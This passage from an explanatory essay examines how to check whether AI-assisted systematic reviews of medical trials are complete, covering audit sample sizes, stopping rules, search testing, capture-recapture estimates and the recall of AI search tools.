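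The formal result doesn't explain that difference either. With only 15 words in view, a reviewer can test each one and be certain that nothing is missing. GPT-5.1 failed at a task that required no search, which suggests that models may overlook omissions even when checking for them takes little effort. Step-by-step reasoning would probably help. In a related test, GPT-5.1 had to list the words that satisfied the rule. Reasoning raised its score, a combined measure of precision and recall where 1 is perfect, from 0.67 to 0.98. The researchers did not try reasoning on the WordNet tasks.

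The experiment is quite different from a real review. Words are much easier to judge than trials, and the reviewing model had no search engine, no known total and no checklist of topics to cover. A checker with access to PubMed can find studies it wouldn't have recalled. Better models are also available now. The ratio of 6 to 7 is therefore a poor guide to how many trials a good checker would miss today, though anyone who has only the list to work from still faces the same difficulty.

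### When the candidates form a closed list

Completeness is much easier to check when the checker can read a finite list that contains every eligible study. The review is then complete exactly when every item it left out from that list is ineligible. The checker can test those items one by one and finish.

Sometimes a computer can do all of this. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* includes a test in which three Qwen2.5 models wrote the rule for a 15-word list as a short program, which a computer then applied to every word. This method scored between 0.98 and 1.00, compared with 0.26 to 0.48 when the same models wrote out the qualifying words directly. Because the program went through the whole list, nothing depended on judging when to stop looking. Eligibility criteria for trials rarely reduce to such a simple rule, but the same procedure works with a slower test.

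Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues had to make this distinction when they built their questions, because a question whose answer is a set needs a complete reference answer. They accepted a set as complete if a document listed all its members or gave their number, or if the question fixed a range of candidates and someone had checked them all. For the remaining sets, AI agents searched for further members, and a person reviewed the results. The researchers did not exclude a plausible candidate just because a search found no evidence about it. They describe the result as a best effort, since proving completeness would require reading all 553 million documents.

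That collection is formally closed because it is fixed and finite, but it is far too large to check completely. A single program that spent one second on each document would need about 17.5 years. A closed list therefore helps only if it is also short enough to check in full.

Yin argues that a claim of completeness means something only within a domain that someone has declared in advance, in terms that anyone can apply. "Polynomial equations up to degree 4" is such a domain, while "whatever the software managed to solve" is circular. A checker can test whether a review includes "every eligible trial among the 10,000 records that this query returned on this date", but not whether it includes "every eligible trial", because that claim has no such boundary. Yin concludes that answers to open questions about the world can be checked for correctness against evidence but cannot be guaranteed to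 be complete.

For trials that screening wrongly rejected, the retrieved records are close to a closed list. The checker can open any of the 9,950 excluded records, and the full paper where the abstract isn't enough. But its eligibility test is imperfect. Suppose that two eligible trials are hidden among the 9,950, and that the test recognises 95% of eligible records and wrongly flags 1% of the others. The checker would flag about 101 records, of which about two would be eligible. If its mistakes on the two trials are independent, it would still have a roughly 10% chance of missing at least one. Checking every record would therefore give strong evidence of completeness, but not proof.

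A trial registry is a public database in which researchers record trials, ideally before they start. A registry is close to a closed list when registration is compulsory for the relevant kind of trial and researchers comply. Suppose a review covers one new drug, and the law has required the manufacturer to register every trial of it. The checker can retrieve all the entries for that drug and check whether each trial is eligible for the review. If 12 are eligible and the review includes 11 of them, the checker can identify the missing trial, which would be impossible from the total alone.

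This depends on whether the entries use a drug name that the checker's query will match and give enough detail to judge eligibility. A registry helps much less with a question such as whether exercise relieves back pain, because some relevant trials may be older than the registry and others may have been small studies that nobody had to register. The checker still needs an open search to find those.

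## Studies retrieved but wrongly excluded: the cost of an audit

In the running example, the 9,950 excluded records form a fixed list, so a checker could screen them all again. At a little over a minute per record, that would take about 172 hours. An audit takes less time because the checker rescreens only a random sample of the excluded records, then uses the result to put an upper bound on how many eligible trials the rest could contain.

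A small sample sets only a loose limit on the number of missed trials. Suppose the checker rescreens 500 excluded records and finds no eligible trial. If the original screening had missed 58 trials, the chance of finding none of them in the sample would be slightly under 5%, so the checker can rule out 58 or more misses with 95% confidence. But 57 misses remain possible, which would mean the review found only 50 of 107 eligible trials, a recall of 47%. The limit is loose because there are about 200 times as many excluded records as included trials, so even a tiny error rate among the exclusions can mean the review missed more trials than it included.

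### How large the sample has to be

Callaghan and Müller-Hansen (2020), in *Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews*, derived a test that gives the required sample size. It starts from the chance that a sample contains none of the missed trials. If the pile holds N records, K of them eligible, and the checker draws n at random, that chance follows the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws from a finite pool without replacement:

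P(none found) = C(N − K, n) / C(N, n) ≈ (1 − n/N)^K

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The approximation on the right uses the chance that each missed trial stays outside the sample, which is 1 − n/N. The audit finds no missed trials only if all K stay outside it.

The checker then works out the smallest K that would put recall below the target. If the review found F trials, the audit adds k more, and the target recall is r, then recall is (F + k) / (F + K). This falls below r once F + K is greater than (F + k) / r. The smallest whole number that does so is:

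K* = ⌊(F + k) / r⌋ − F + 1

The half-brackets mean rounding down. If K* missed trials would produce an audit result this good less than 5% of the time, the checker can reject the idea that recall is below target. Larger numbers of missed trials would be even less likely to produce such a result, so the checker only has to test the smallest number.

If the review found 50 trials and the audit adds none, a 95% recall target gives K* = ⌊50 / 0.95⌋ − 50 + 1 = 3. Recall would be 96% (50 out of 52) with two missed trials and 94% (50 out of 53) with three. For a sample of n of the N excluded records to miss all three trials less than 5% of the time, (1 − n/N)³ must be below 0.05, so n/N must be about 63%. The checker therefore has to rescreen about 6,280 of the 9,950 excluded records and find no missed trials.

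| Trials found | Recall to be shown | Misses to rule out | Excluded records to rescreen, with none eligible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 90% | 6 | 39% (about 3,910) |
| 50 | 95% | 3 | 63% (about 6,280) |
| 50 | 99% | 1 | 95% (about 9,450) |
| 500 | 95% | 27 | 10.5% (about 1,000) |

All four rows assume 95% confidence and a search that returned 10,000 records. A review with 500 included studies needs a much smaller audit because it can miss 26 studies and still have 95% recall, and if it missed 27, even a small audit would probably find at least one of them. Reviews of narrow medical questions need larger audits because they often have only a few dozen trials or fewer to include.

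If an eligible trial turns up, the checker adds it to the review, but the audit gets longer. K* rises to 4 after one trial is found, and the checker has to reach about 75% of the pile without finding another.

### What the test saves, and later versions of it

Callaghan and Müller-Hansen designed the test for a different setting, in which people screen the records while a machine-learning model keeps moving the most promising ones to the front. The screeners use the test to decide when they can stop. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen simulated this on 21 sets of records from past reviews, 100 times each, aiming for 95% recall with 95% confidence. The version that draws a true random sample saved an average of 15% of the screening and stopped too early in 3.29% of runs. A second version, which treats the most recently screened records as if they were a random sample, saved 17%, the figure in the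 paper's abstract, and stopped too early in 0.95% of runs. Stopping after 50 irrelevant records in a row, a common rule of thumb, saved 41% but missed the recall target in 39% of runs.

Better ranking would raise the 17% somewhat, since the researchers deliberately used a basic model, but it would not remove the work of proving that the relevant papers had been found. In one of their datasets, with 47 relevant papers among 5,999, people had found 45 of them after screening only 970 records. They then had to rule out three misses among the remaining 5,029, which by the formula above takes at least another 3,180 records, more than three times as many as they had screened to find the 45. In a dataset with 240 relevant papers, they had to rule out 13 misses among 3,369 records, for which a sample of about 690 containing no relevant papers is enough.

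The researchers have since tried to make the test less cautious. The 2020 version assumes that a relevant record is no more likely to come up next than an irrelevant one, although the ranking is supposed to put relevant records first. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen (2023), in *Trustworthy stopping criteria for reliable work savings from machine learning prioritised screening*, replaced this assumption with a "biased urn", in which relevant records are, say, five times as likely to come up. Work savings then came close to the theoretical maximum when they set the bias accurately. In a live review nobody knows the bias, and the guide to the BuscarPy software, *Calculate stopping criteria*, describes estimating it safely as unfinished work. PIK, the Potsdam climate institute that hosts the software, warns that the method has been validated only with the bias set to 1, which is the same as the 2020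 test.

A checker auditing a machine-made review should be wary of assuming that a ranking of the rejected trials will make the wrongly excluded ones easier to find. If the model that wrongly rejected a trial also produces the ranking, it may well put that trial near the bottom, and the checker would then be less likely to reach it than by drawing trials at random.

Stricter recall targets save little screening. In *A Simulation Study Assessing a Stopping Rule*, requiring 99% recall with 99% confidence cut screening by less than 10%, even in the largest dataset. The saving is even smaller in the running example, because a single miss would put recall below 99%, and the checker would have to rescreen 99% of the pile to be 99% confident that nothing was missed.

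Fletcher and Stevenson (2026), in *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews*, asked when the evidence is sufficient for a decision instead of aiming for high recall. They used 135 questions about the accuracy of medical tests, such as whether a test detects at least 75% of cases. Their better method stops screening once the pooled estimate is more than a margin of error away from the threshold. For questions about detection, it skipped 74% of the records and found only 41.5% of the relevant papers, but reached the same decision as the full evidence 92.6% of the time. That may suit someone who needs a quick yes or no, but it doesn't help a reader who wants to know whether the list of trials is complete.

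### Three missed trials against three wrong numbers

The audit needs a large sample partly because three errors of any kind are easy to miss. To rule out three wrong numbers among the 1,000 items the review reports, the checker also has to test about 63% of them and find no mistakes. That is about 630 items, compared with 6,280 records in the audit of exclusions. On this comparison, the whole difference comes from the size of the pool being sampled.

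Comparing by percentages gives a larger gap. A precision of 95% allows 50 wrong numbers among 1,000, and the checker can rule out 51 by testing 56 items and finding no errors. A recall of 95% allows only two missed trials. The larger gap is partly due to the choice of unit, since each missed trial means 20 missing data items, so comparing equal numbers is fairer.

The available timings are rough and come from different studies. In *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review*, Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig logged how long people took to screen 1,131 records on the social meaning of gaze. The lead reviewer needed 1.04 minutes per record, and a team of four trained students needed 1.44. At those rates, screening 6,280 records takes between 109 and 151 hours. The six-review study of AI-assisted extraction implies about half a minute per data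 item, or 6 hours for 630 items. At the more cautious minute per item assumed earlier, checking them would take about 10.5 hours. The audit of exclusions therefore takes roughly 10 to 25 times as long as an equally strict audit of the reported numbers, not counting any time spent checking the full text of doubtful records.

### Screeners who miss studies

These figures assume that the checker recognises every eligible trial in the sample, but real screeners miss some. Of the 316 papers that turned out to be eligible, the lead reviewer found 82.9% and the student team found 82.3%. The best of seven runs with language models found 83.9%, but it kept 57% of all records for full reading, compared with 42% for the lead reviewer.

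If a checker rereads a share f of the excluded records and recognises a share s of the eligible trials they read, they miss each wrongly excluded trial with probability 1 − fs. With three such trials, fs has to reach about 63% for a 95% chance of finding at least one. If s is below 63%, the checker can't reach that 95% chance even by rereading every excluded record.

Here, s should be the checker's success rate on the trials the machine missed, which are probably harder than average. Figalová and colleagues published enough data on overlaps to calculate this for one run with GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model. That run missed 55 of the 316 eligible papers.

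| Who rescreens | Share of the model's 55 misses caught | Excluded records to rescreen in the running example | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A perfect screener at the lead reviewer's speed | 100% | 63% | 109 hours |
| Lead reviewer | 84% | 76% | 130 hours |
| Student team | 64% | 99% | 237 hours |
| The same model, run again | 27% | Rescreening everything is not enough | – |

Running the model again needed only 12 to 24 minutes of a person's attention for the 1,131 records, but two runs of one model are a much weaker audit than two people, because the model tends to repeat its own mistakes. The two runs agreed on 91.7% of the records and had nearly identical recall, and both missed the same 40 eligible papers. The lead reviewer and the students each missed about as many papers as the model did, but they missed only 6 in common.

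The human rates in the table are probably too high. The researchers could establish eligibility only for papers that at least one of four workflows (the lead reviewer, the students, and one run each of two models) had sent on for full reading. The lead reviewer, the students or the other model had therefore caught every known eligible paper that GPT-5.4 missed. The lead reviewer also made the final eligibility decisions alone. Nobody read the papers behind the 209 records that all four workflows rejected, and the team could not obtain another 63 papers. If 10 of those 209 were eligible, the lead reviewer's recall would be 80.4% instead of 82.9%. Figalová and colleagues call their figure "operational" recall for this reason.

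People make mistakes both when checking data items and when rescreening abstracts, so allowing for human error increases the estimated work for both tasks. But someone checking a number has the right answer on the page in front of them, while an abstract may not contain enough information to recognise an eligible trial.

### An audit of 207 exclusions

Few published reviews include an audit detailed enough to test these calculations, but *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) does. It reviews the use of language models to decide whether software has behaved correctly. Claude Opus 4.8 screened 2,245 records by title and abstract, kept 178 and rejected 2,067. Both researchers then screened 385 of these records without seeing the model's decisions or each other's. The 385 were all 178 records the model had kept and a random 10% sample of its rejections (207 records), spread across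 the reasons it had given.

A check of 207 rejected records found one that the model should have kept, a rate of 0.48% (confidence interval 0.01% to 2.66%). At that rate, the model would have wrongly rejected about nine more among the 1,860 records that nobody checked, with a range of 0 to 50.

Mughal and Bilal also report that the model's recall was 99.1%, because it kept 114 of the 115 records they decided to keep. That figure is correct for the 385 records they checked, but it overstates the model's recall across all the records. The 385 include everything the model kept but only a tenth of what it rejected, so most of its misses would be among the records they didn't check. Adding the nine projected misses lowers recall to about 92%, and adding 50 lowers it to 69%.

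The audit was too small to show 95% recall. By Callaghan and Müller-Hansen's test, the researchers would have had to rule out eight misses, and a 10% sample would contain at most one of the eight about 81% of the time. Even with no misses in the sample, they would have needed to check about 720 rejections, or about 35% of the total. However, a missed record is not necessarily a missed study. The researchers kept 115 records, one of them a duplicate, and only 54 of the other 114 remained after a full reading. Nine missed records might therefore mean about four missed studies, and the one miss they found was a borderline case.

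### otto-SR and human reviews as a reference standard

The audits so far use human decisions as the reference standard, but tests of otto-SR, the automated review system, show that those decisions can be unreliable. According to *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, otto-SR screened 32,357 records from five published reviews with a recall of 96.7%, compared with 81.7% for graduate-level researchers. Christian Cao's 2026 conference abstract on the system describes the human process as a traditional workflow with two reviewers, so the lower figure does not come from one person screening alone. Both otto-SR and the researchers wrongly kept roughly 2% of ineligible records.

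The reference standard was the set of studies that the original reviewers included after reading the full papers. Any study they overlooked counts as ineligible, so a system is penalized for finding it. A study that everyone overlooked has no effect on anyone's recall. The score therefore measures how well otto-SR recovers what earlier reviewers found, and its true recall could be lower. Two trained people missed 18% of the studies on the original lists, so the teams who drew up those lists probably missed some too.

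In a later phase, otto-SR redid the main analyses of 12 Cochrane reviews, working through 146,276 records in two days. It found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the original reviews. Two people reviewed every discrepancy, so the 50 extra studies are unlikely to be simple software errors, but it is harder to say whether the original authors were wrong to leave them out. The June 2025 abstract gave a median of two extra studies per review and called them "likely missed by the original authors". The later abstract drops that phrase and gives the totals, 114 and 64. Both describe the work as reproducing and updating the reviews, and neither separates studies that the original searches returned from studies published afterwards.

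The comparison therefore gives only a very wide range for human recall. If all 50 studies were available to the original reviewers, their recall was at best 64 out of 114, or 56%. If all 50 came out after the original searches, the reviewers may have missed nothing. The truth is presumably somewhere between, so 114 against 64 is not a measure of how often people overlook studies. The comparison does show that using an old review as an answer key can understate a system's precision. Scored against the original 64 studies, a system that returned all 114 would have a precision of 56%, even though every study it returned was eligible.

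The same problem appears in *Systematic Literature Reviews With Two Multi-Agentic Systems And Human-In-The-Loop* (2026), in which AI agents rescreened 1,784 trial records for a published analysis of 29 trials. The rescreening found 17 more eligible studies. Of these, 15 were among the 100 records on which the agents could not agree and two people had to decide. Some of the 17 may again have been published after the analysis.

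New human labels don't guarantee a better standard. *From Sentiment Classification to Actionable and Responsible Feedback* (2026), a review of research on student evaluations of teaching, used one person's labels for 60 records as its answer key. The automated screening missed 4 of the 38 records that person would have included. On a different set of 51 records, two people agreed on whether to keep or drop 36 of them, only slightly more than expected by chance given how often each person chose each label. With so much disagreement, some of the four misses could be mistakes in the key.

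### What official guidance asks reviewers to check

Cochrane's rule requires authors to verify a language model's output or validate the tool. This is much harder to do for exclusions than for reported numbers. Verifying every exclusion means screening all the records again, which undoes most of the work the tool saves. Validation means estimating the tool's recall, and the rule doesn't specify how large a sample is needed.

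A random sample of the retrieved records is a poor way to validate a tool when eligible studies are rare. In the running example, 1,000 randomly chosen records would include about five eligible trials. Even if the tool kept all five, its true recall could be as low as 55%. To show 95% recall this way, the tool would have to keep 59 out of 59 eligible trials, but the whole review contains fewer than 59.

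CESAR, Cochrane's trial of AI tools, uses less demanding cut-offs than an audit would. A tool that found 45 of 50 eligible trials would pass, because its recall of 90% is above the 80% floor and its confidence interval, about 78% to 97%, extends past 95%. The cut-offs are sensible for discarding bad tools, but passing them does not show that a tool finds 95% of studies.

There is less guidance on stopping screening early. Callaghan, Müller-Hansen and colleagues (2024), in *Computer-assisted screening in systematic evidence synthesis requires robust and well-evaluated stopping criteria*, point out that version 6.4 of Cochrane's Handbook does not recommend it and gives reviewers no way to tell a well-founded stopping rule from a poor one. PRISMA's guidelines cover reporting which automation tools reviewers used, but not why they stopped screening. Callaghan and colleagues say any stopping rule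 should state a target recall and a confidence level, and should work without settings that depend on knowing the answer in advance. Stopping after 50 irrelevant records in a row meets none of these criteria. In the worst 5% of simulated runs, this rule found 53% of the relevant records or fewer.

Health technology agencies, which advise governments on which treatments to fund, have also said little. *A systematic literature review (SLR) on the adoption of artificial intelligence-assisted SLRS* compares their methods guides. Germany's IQWiG accepts validated classifiers to help screen titles and abstracts, and Britain's NICE recognises that AI can help to sort study designs and prioritise records. The European network EUnetHTA mentions screening software but makes no recommendation about AI. None of the three has issued formal recommendations on AI-assisted data extraction.

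## Studies the search never found: the cost of searching again

An audit of the excluded records covers only what the search returned. Suppose the query in the running example returned 50 eligible trials, all of which screening correctly kept, but missed another 10. A checker who rescreened all 9,950 excluded records without error would find nothing wrong. The review's recall would appear to be 100%, when it was really 50 out of 60, or 83%.

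Sampling the rest of the database is impractical because eligible trials are so rare there. If the database holds 30 million records, including the 10 missed trials, the checker would have to read about 26% of it, or nearly 8 million records, for a 95% chance of finding even one of those trials. At a minute per record, that would take about 130,000 hours. In practice, the checker has to test the search by repeating the reviewers' work of choosing databases, writing a query and screening the results.

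*A new method for testing reproducibility in systematic reviews was developed* describes a team that repeated a quarter of one published review. The team disagreed with the original on only one extracted data item, but they could not fully reproduce the number of database hits and found larger differences in which studies qualified.

### Reviewing and testing the query

The check that takes the least work is to ask a search specialist, usually a librarian, to read the query, because this adds no new records to screen. Many specialists use a checklist called PRESS (Peer Review of Electronic Search Strategies). According to *What editors, reviewers, researchers and librarians need to know*, they use it to check whether the query fits the research question, whether its concepts are too narrow or too broad, and whether it uses AND, OR and NOT correctly. The checklist also covers subject headings,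 the standard topic labels that databases attach to records.

Specialists can find errors in many published searches. Salvador-Oliván, Marco-Cuenca and Arquero-Avilés (2019), in *Errors in search strategies used in systematic reviews*, examined 137 published PubMed queries and found that 78.1% had errors that could lower recall. Over half lacked synonyms, and almost half lacked variant forms of a word, such as "hypertensive" alongside "hypertension". But a missing synonym loses a trial only if the trial's record contains none of the words in the query, so a specialist can tell that a query is flawed without knowing whether it missed anything. *PRISMA-S*, a reporting guideline for searches, lists fewer errors as a main benefit of expert review, and an increase in the number of relevant records found only as a possible one.

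This check also requires a search query that a person can read. Elicit, a commercial AI research assistant, takes a question in ordinary language and picks the papers it ranks as most relevant. Lau and Golder (2025), in *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Evidence Syntheses*, found this step less transparent and less reproducible than a conventional database search.

A checker can measure a query's performance by testing it on studies already known to be eligible. Lagisz, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A practical guide to evaluating sensitivity of literature search strings*, describe a simple way to do this:

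1. Collect eligible studies from sources other than the database search, such as older reviews and experts' recommendations.
2. Look up each study's identification number in the database, and set aside any study the database doesn't hold.
3. Join the remaining numbers with OR, then combine that list with the query using AND.
4. Divide the number of records returned by the number of known studies in the database.

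The result is called relative recall because it is measured against the known studies. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of AI research, took its known studies from the reference lists of two earlier surveys, which contained 83 papers that met its criteria. Its relative recall was 0.95, with a confidence interval from 0.88 to 0.98.

A small test set gives only a rough estimate of a query's recall. If a query returns all 10 of 10 known trials, its true recall could still be as low as 74%. That figure assumes the 10 are typical of all eligible trials, which they probably aren't, since trials that experts remember and older reviews cite are likely to be easier to find. Lagisz and colleagues say there is no objective way to judge whether a test set is representative. The estimate also becomes less useful if reviewers keep editing the query until it returns every known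 study, unless they hold some of those studies back for a final test.

Testing a search against known studies is quick once someone has collected those studies, but reviewers almost never report doing it. Lagisz and colleagues looked at 100 systematic reviews from many fields and 100 Cochrane protocols, all published in 2022, and only one in each group mentioned such a test.

### Following citations and searching registries

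Checkers can also track citations by looking through the papers that the included trials cite and the later papers that cite those trials. This can turn up a trial whose abstract uses unexpected words, because citations don't depend on the search query. If each of the 50 trials in the running example has 40 references, the checker has at most 2,000 cited titles to look through, plus the later papers. *Balanced crystalloids versus saline for critically ill patients*, an overview of earlier reviews, found 12 eligible reviews through database searches. Citation tracking produced three more candidates, two of which qualified. The database searches had therefore found at most 86% of the eligible reviews (12 of 14).

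Following citations works badly for trials that few people cite. Trial registries can help find some of these, including trials that finished but never appeared in a journal. The checker then has to match each registry entry to any publications and may need to ask the researchers for results. But two of the four reviews that Lau and Golder studied were Cochrane reviews that had included registry searches, and each still missed four eligible papers that Elicit found.

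### The price of a second search

The most thorough check is for someone else to search again, with different words and preferably different databases. A new search of the same databases can't find studies they don't hold. *Boolean versus ranked querying for biomedical systematic reviews* cites older research in which searches of MEDLINE, the main database within PubMed, missed between 30% and 80% of published randomised trials. Trials have become easier to find there since 1994, but reviewers still routinely search several databases.

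Writing the queries takes less time than screening the results. In one study cited by Clark and colleagues, people took 644 minutes, or almost 11 hours, to design their searches. Suppose the second search in the running example returns another 10,000 records, half of them new. Screening those 5,000 new records at the lead reviewer's pace in the gaze study, 1.04 minutes each, takes about 87 hours. Search design and screening together take roughly 97 hours before anyone reads a full paper, compared with 17 hours to check all 1,000 reported numbers.

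Rerunning the original query takes less work, but it only shows whether the reviewers ran and reported it properly, and it is often impossible. Rethlefsen, Brigham and colleagues (2023), in *Systematic review search strategies are poorly reported and not reproducible*, tried to repeat 453 database searches from 100 reviews. They got within 10% of the original number of results for only 47 searches (10.4%), and only one review was fully reproducible. Much of the problem was poor reporting. They could compare old and new totals for only 88 searches, and 53% of those were within 10%. Almost a third of the 453 searches needed an expert to fill in or correct details before anyone could run them.

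A machine can avoid the reporting problem by logging every query, but a chatbot may give a different list each time. Liu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI chatbots find what experts would*, put questions from 20 Cochrane reviews to three chatbots with web search, and repeated each prompt four times. For each pair of answers, they divided the number of eligible studies in both by the number in either. The average was 0.80 for ChatGPT, 0.61 for Claude and 0.56 for Gemini, where 1 would mean identical lists.

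The checker could also skip the detailed query and have a model read every record on a broad topic. *Using large language models to directly screen electronic databases* (2025) tested this on all 6,377 PubMed records from September 2024 that matched the single word "diabetes". GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, kept all 210 reports of randomised trials, while Cochrane's standard filter for such trials missed one. But identifying a randomised trial is much easier than applying a review's full criteria, and at that monthly rate, ten years would produce about 765,000 records.

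### How much AI searches find

An AI search can be far quicker than a human one. *Comparing Manual and ChatGPT Deep Research on Systematic Search and Selection* compared the two on one question about dental implants. Two reviewers needed 13 and 15 hours to search for and select studies. ChatGPT's Deep Research mode, which searches the web and writes a report, took 19 minutes including validation, but it found fewer than half of the eligible studies.

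Poor recall is common in these tests. By October 2025, a continuing review for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality had found 18 evaluations of 22 AI search tools. Adam (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Literature Search*, reports their median recall as 17%, ranging from 0% to 97%. An earlier review by Clark and colleagues found only three such evaluations, in which the tools missed 68% to 96% of the relevant studies.

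More recent tests vary in what they ask the AI to do. Lau and Golder gave Elicit the questions from four published reviews, while Liu and colleagues asked chatbots for individual studies. In *TaxoBench* (2026), Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues had seven deep-research agents look for the papers cited in surveys of language-model research and measured how many they found. In *Chained Prompting for Better Systematic Review Search Strategies* (2026), an AI system wrote PubMed queries instead of choosing papers itself.

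| Test | AI system | Studies to find | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lau and Golder | Elicit Pro, early 2025 | Papers included in four reviews, plus eligible extras | 26% to 69%, average 40% |
| *Comparing Manual and ChatGPT Deep Research on Systematic Search and Selection* | ChatGPT Deep Research | 23 papers on dental implants | 48% |
| Liu and colleagues | ChatGPT (GPT-5.5) | 442 studies in 20 Cochrane reviews | 63% per answer |
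| Liu and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 5 | The same 442 studies | 37% per answer |
| Liu and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Pro | The same 442 studies | 17% per answer |
| Zhang and colleagues | Seven deep-research agents | Papers cited in 72 surveys | 3% to 21% |
| *Chained Prompting for Better Systematic Review Search Strategies* | AI-written PubMed queries | Studies included in 81 reviews | 62%, then 87% with a better prompt |

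The lowest figures are partly unfair to the agents, because surveys cite a selection of papers and don't try to list everything. Zhang and colleagues later retested with three newer agents, and the best reached 25%. Liu and colleagues used ordinary chat modes, which produced about 11 studies per answer on average and so couldn't provide long lists. Elicit has also changed since Lau and Golder tested it, when it considered only the 500 papers it ranked highest. *Patient-centered access to mental health care at selected life-course stages* used Elicit to rank 5,000 records in July 2026, though it still planned conventional searches to extend Elicit's coverage.

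AI-written queries did best, perhaps because the database then returns everything that matches instead of a short selection. They were also unreliable. In the first version of the system, 18 of 81 queries found none of the target studies. A better prompt for breaking the question into patients, treatment, comparison and outcome cut that number to three, and 62 queries then found every target. A checker would not know how well a query worked without testing it on known studies.

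According to Adam, researchers can evaluate search tools only retrospectively, on studies that reviewers have already found, which favours studies that are easy to find. For example, in *MetaSyn*, Xie, Su and colleagues (2026) built a test from 422 published meta-analyses and a pool of 140,585 PubMed articles. On average, they could match only 52% of the listed titles to a PubMed record, and systems are scored only on the matched ones. Some of the other titles may be in PubMed but have failed to match. Others are presumably missing from PubMed, and a search is most likely to miss those studies.

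Sung, Altahsh and Garrison (2026), in *AI-Assisted Systematic Review*, also tested AI on Cochrane reviews, but they measured ranking rather than searching. They reran the published searches for 25 reviews and had GPT-5 rank the abstracts. It put 79.4% of the main trial reports in the top 15%, but a screener would have had to read past 89% of the abstracts to reach the last report. For 10 reviews, ASReview put 89% of the included papers among the first 500 abstracts it presented. Neither result covers studies the original searches missed.

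### Estimating what two searches both missed

Two independent searches give a checker some information about studies that neither found. The method, capture-recapture, comes from ecology, where researchers catch and mark some fish, release them, and count the marked fish in a second catch.

Suppose one search finds 40 eligible studies and another finds 35, with 28 in common. The second search found 28 of the first search's 40, or 70%. If it found 70% of all eligible studies too, then its 35 studies are 70% of the total, and the total is 50. In general:

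Estimated total = (found by first × found by second) / found by both = (40 × 35) / 28 = 50

Together the searches found 40 + 35 − 28 = 47 different studies, so about three remain unseen. The estimate assumes that the searches are independent: a study found by the first is no more likely than any other to turn up in the second. It also assumes that each search could have found any of the studies.

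If there are also 10 eligible trials that neither search could reach, perhaps because they exist only as theses in a university library, the true total is 60. The searches still find 40 and 35 studies with 28 in common, so the estimate is still 50. The checker would think that the two searches had found 94% of the eligible studies, when they had found 78%. The usual margin of error, 47 to about 54 here, doesn't include the true total because it allows for chance but not for unreachable trials.

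Capture-recapture can also show when a recall score is too high. For the Cochrane review of breast reconstruction, Lau and Golder put the traditional search's recall at 91%, because it had found 41 of the 45 eligible papers that either method found. But it had found only 12 of the 16 that Elicit found. The formula gives a total of about 55 eligible papers, which would lower the traditional search's recall to 75%. That estimate is very rough because the two methods had only 12 papers in common, but 91% is best read as an upper limit.

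### Why two AI searches can miss the same trials

Liu and colleagues' results allow a direct test of the formula, because the chatbots were looking for 442 known studies. The table uses all of each chatbot's answers and, for comparison, two human screening workflows from *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review*.

| Pair | Found by first | Found by second | Found by both | Estimated total | Known total |
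|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and ChatGPT | 236 | 303 | 212 | 337 | 442 |
| ChatGPT and Gemini | 303 | 119 | 115 | 314 | 442 |
| Claude and Gemini | 236 | 119 | 110 | 255 | 442 |
| Lead reviewer and student team (screening) | 262 | 260 | 212 | 321 | 316 |

The estimates from all three pairs of chatbots were far too low. Claude and ChatGPT found 327 different studies between them, so by the formula about 10 should have remained, but 115 did. ChatGPT found 69% of all the studies but 97% of those that Gemini found, so their successes were far from independent. The human screeners' estimate was close to the known total, but they were judging the same retrieved records rather than searching, and the true total may be higher than 316.

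Combining 20 questions makes the chatbots look more alike than they would on a single question, because some topics are easier for all of them. But they also shared a tendency to miss smaller trials. Of the 442 studies, 114 appeared in none of the 720 answers. Those 114 had a median of 97 participants, compared with 195 for the rest. After allowing for publication year, citations and open access, each doubling of a trial's size raised its odds of appearing in at least one answer by 50%.

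Different AI systems may miss the same studies because they are trained on much of the same text, use similar search terms and rely on the same online sources. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often choose the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models agree more often when they are wrong. Better models may therefore miss fewer trials, but a second model may still tend to miss the same ones as the first.

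A different model is still a better second checker than the same model again. In *When Does a Second Model Help* (2026), language models reviewed work that contained 150 known errors. Two reviews by different models found 85 of the errors (56.7%), compared with 42.7% for two reviews by the same model. In the mixed pair, both reviews caught 35 of the same errors. Capture-recapture would use those counts to estimate a total of at most 103 errors instead of 150, because even different models overlapped too much for the formula to work.

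AI searches sometimes overlap very little. *Idea2Prior* (2026) compared systems that look for earlier papers related to a research idea, and found that one system's list covered only 6% to 34% of another's. Each system may be choosing a different short list from many relevant papers, so they could all still miss the same small trial despite the low overlap.

A second search is more likely to help if it has different weaknesses from the first. In Lau and Golder's comparison, Elicit missed 91 papers that the original reviews had included. Better searching could have found 76 of them, because they were in the database Elicit searches. The traditional search for the fertility review missed four trials because MEDLINE and Embase, another large medical database, did not index them. Elicit found all four.

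## How much a missed trial or a wrong number changes the result

A second search can take about a hundred hours and find only a few small trials. If those trials would barely change the review's result, the checker might do better to spend that time checking the reported numbers. The arithmetic of pooling explains why this argument applies to only some missing trials.

### Ten trials and one pooled estimate

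Most meta-analyses weight each trial by the inverse of its variance, which is the square of its standard error. If trial i has the estimate yᵢ and the standard error sᵢ, then:

- Weight of the trial: wᵢ = 1 / sᵢ²
- Pooled estimate: Σwᵢyᵢ / Σwᵢ
- Standard error of the pooled estimate: 1 / √Σwᵢ

Suppose a review pools ten trials, each with a standardized mean difference of 0.20 and a standard error of 0.20. Each trial's weight is 1 / 0.04 = 25, so the total weight is 250. The pooled estimate is 0.20, with a standard error of 1 / √250 = 0.063. The table shows how the result would change if the checker added trials the review had missed, or if the software had entered one trial wrongly. Missed trials have a standard error of 0.20 unless the table gives another.

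| Change to the ten trials | Pooled estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.08 to 0.32 |
| Add one missed trial at −0.20 | 0.164 | 0.05 to 0.28 |
| Add five missed trials at 0 | 0.133 | 0.03 to 0.23 |
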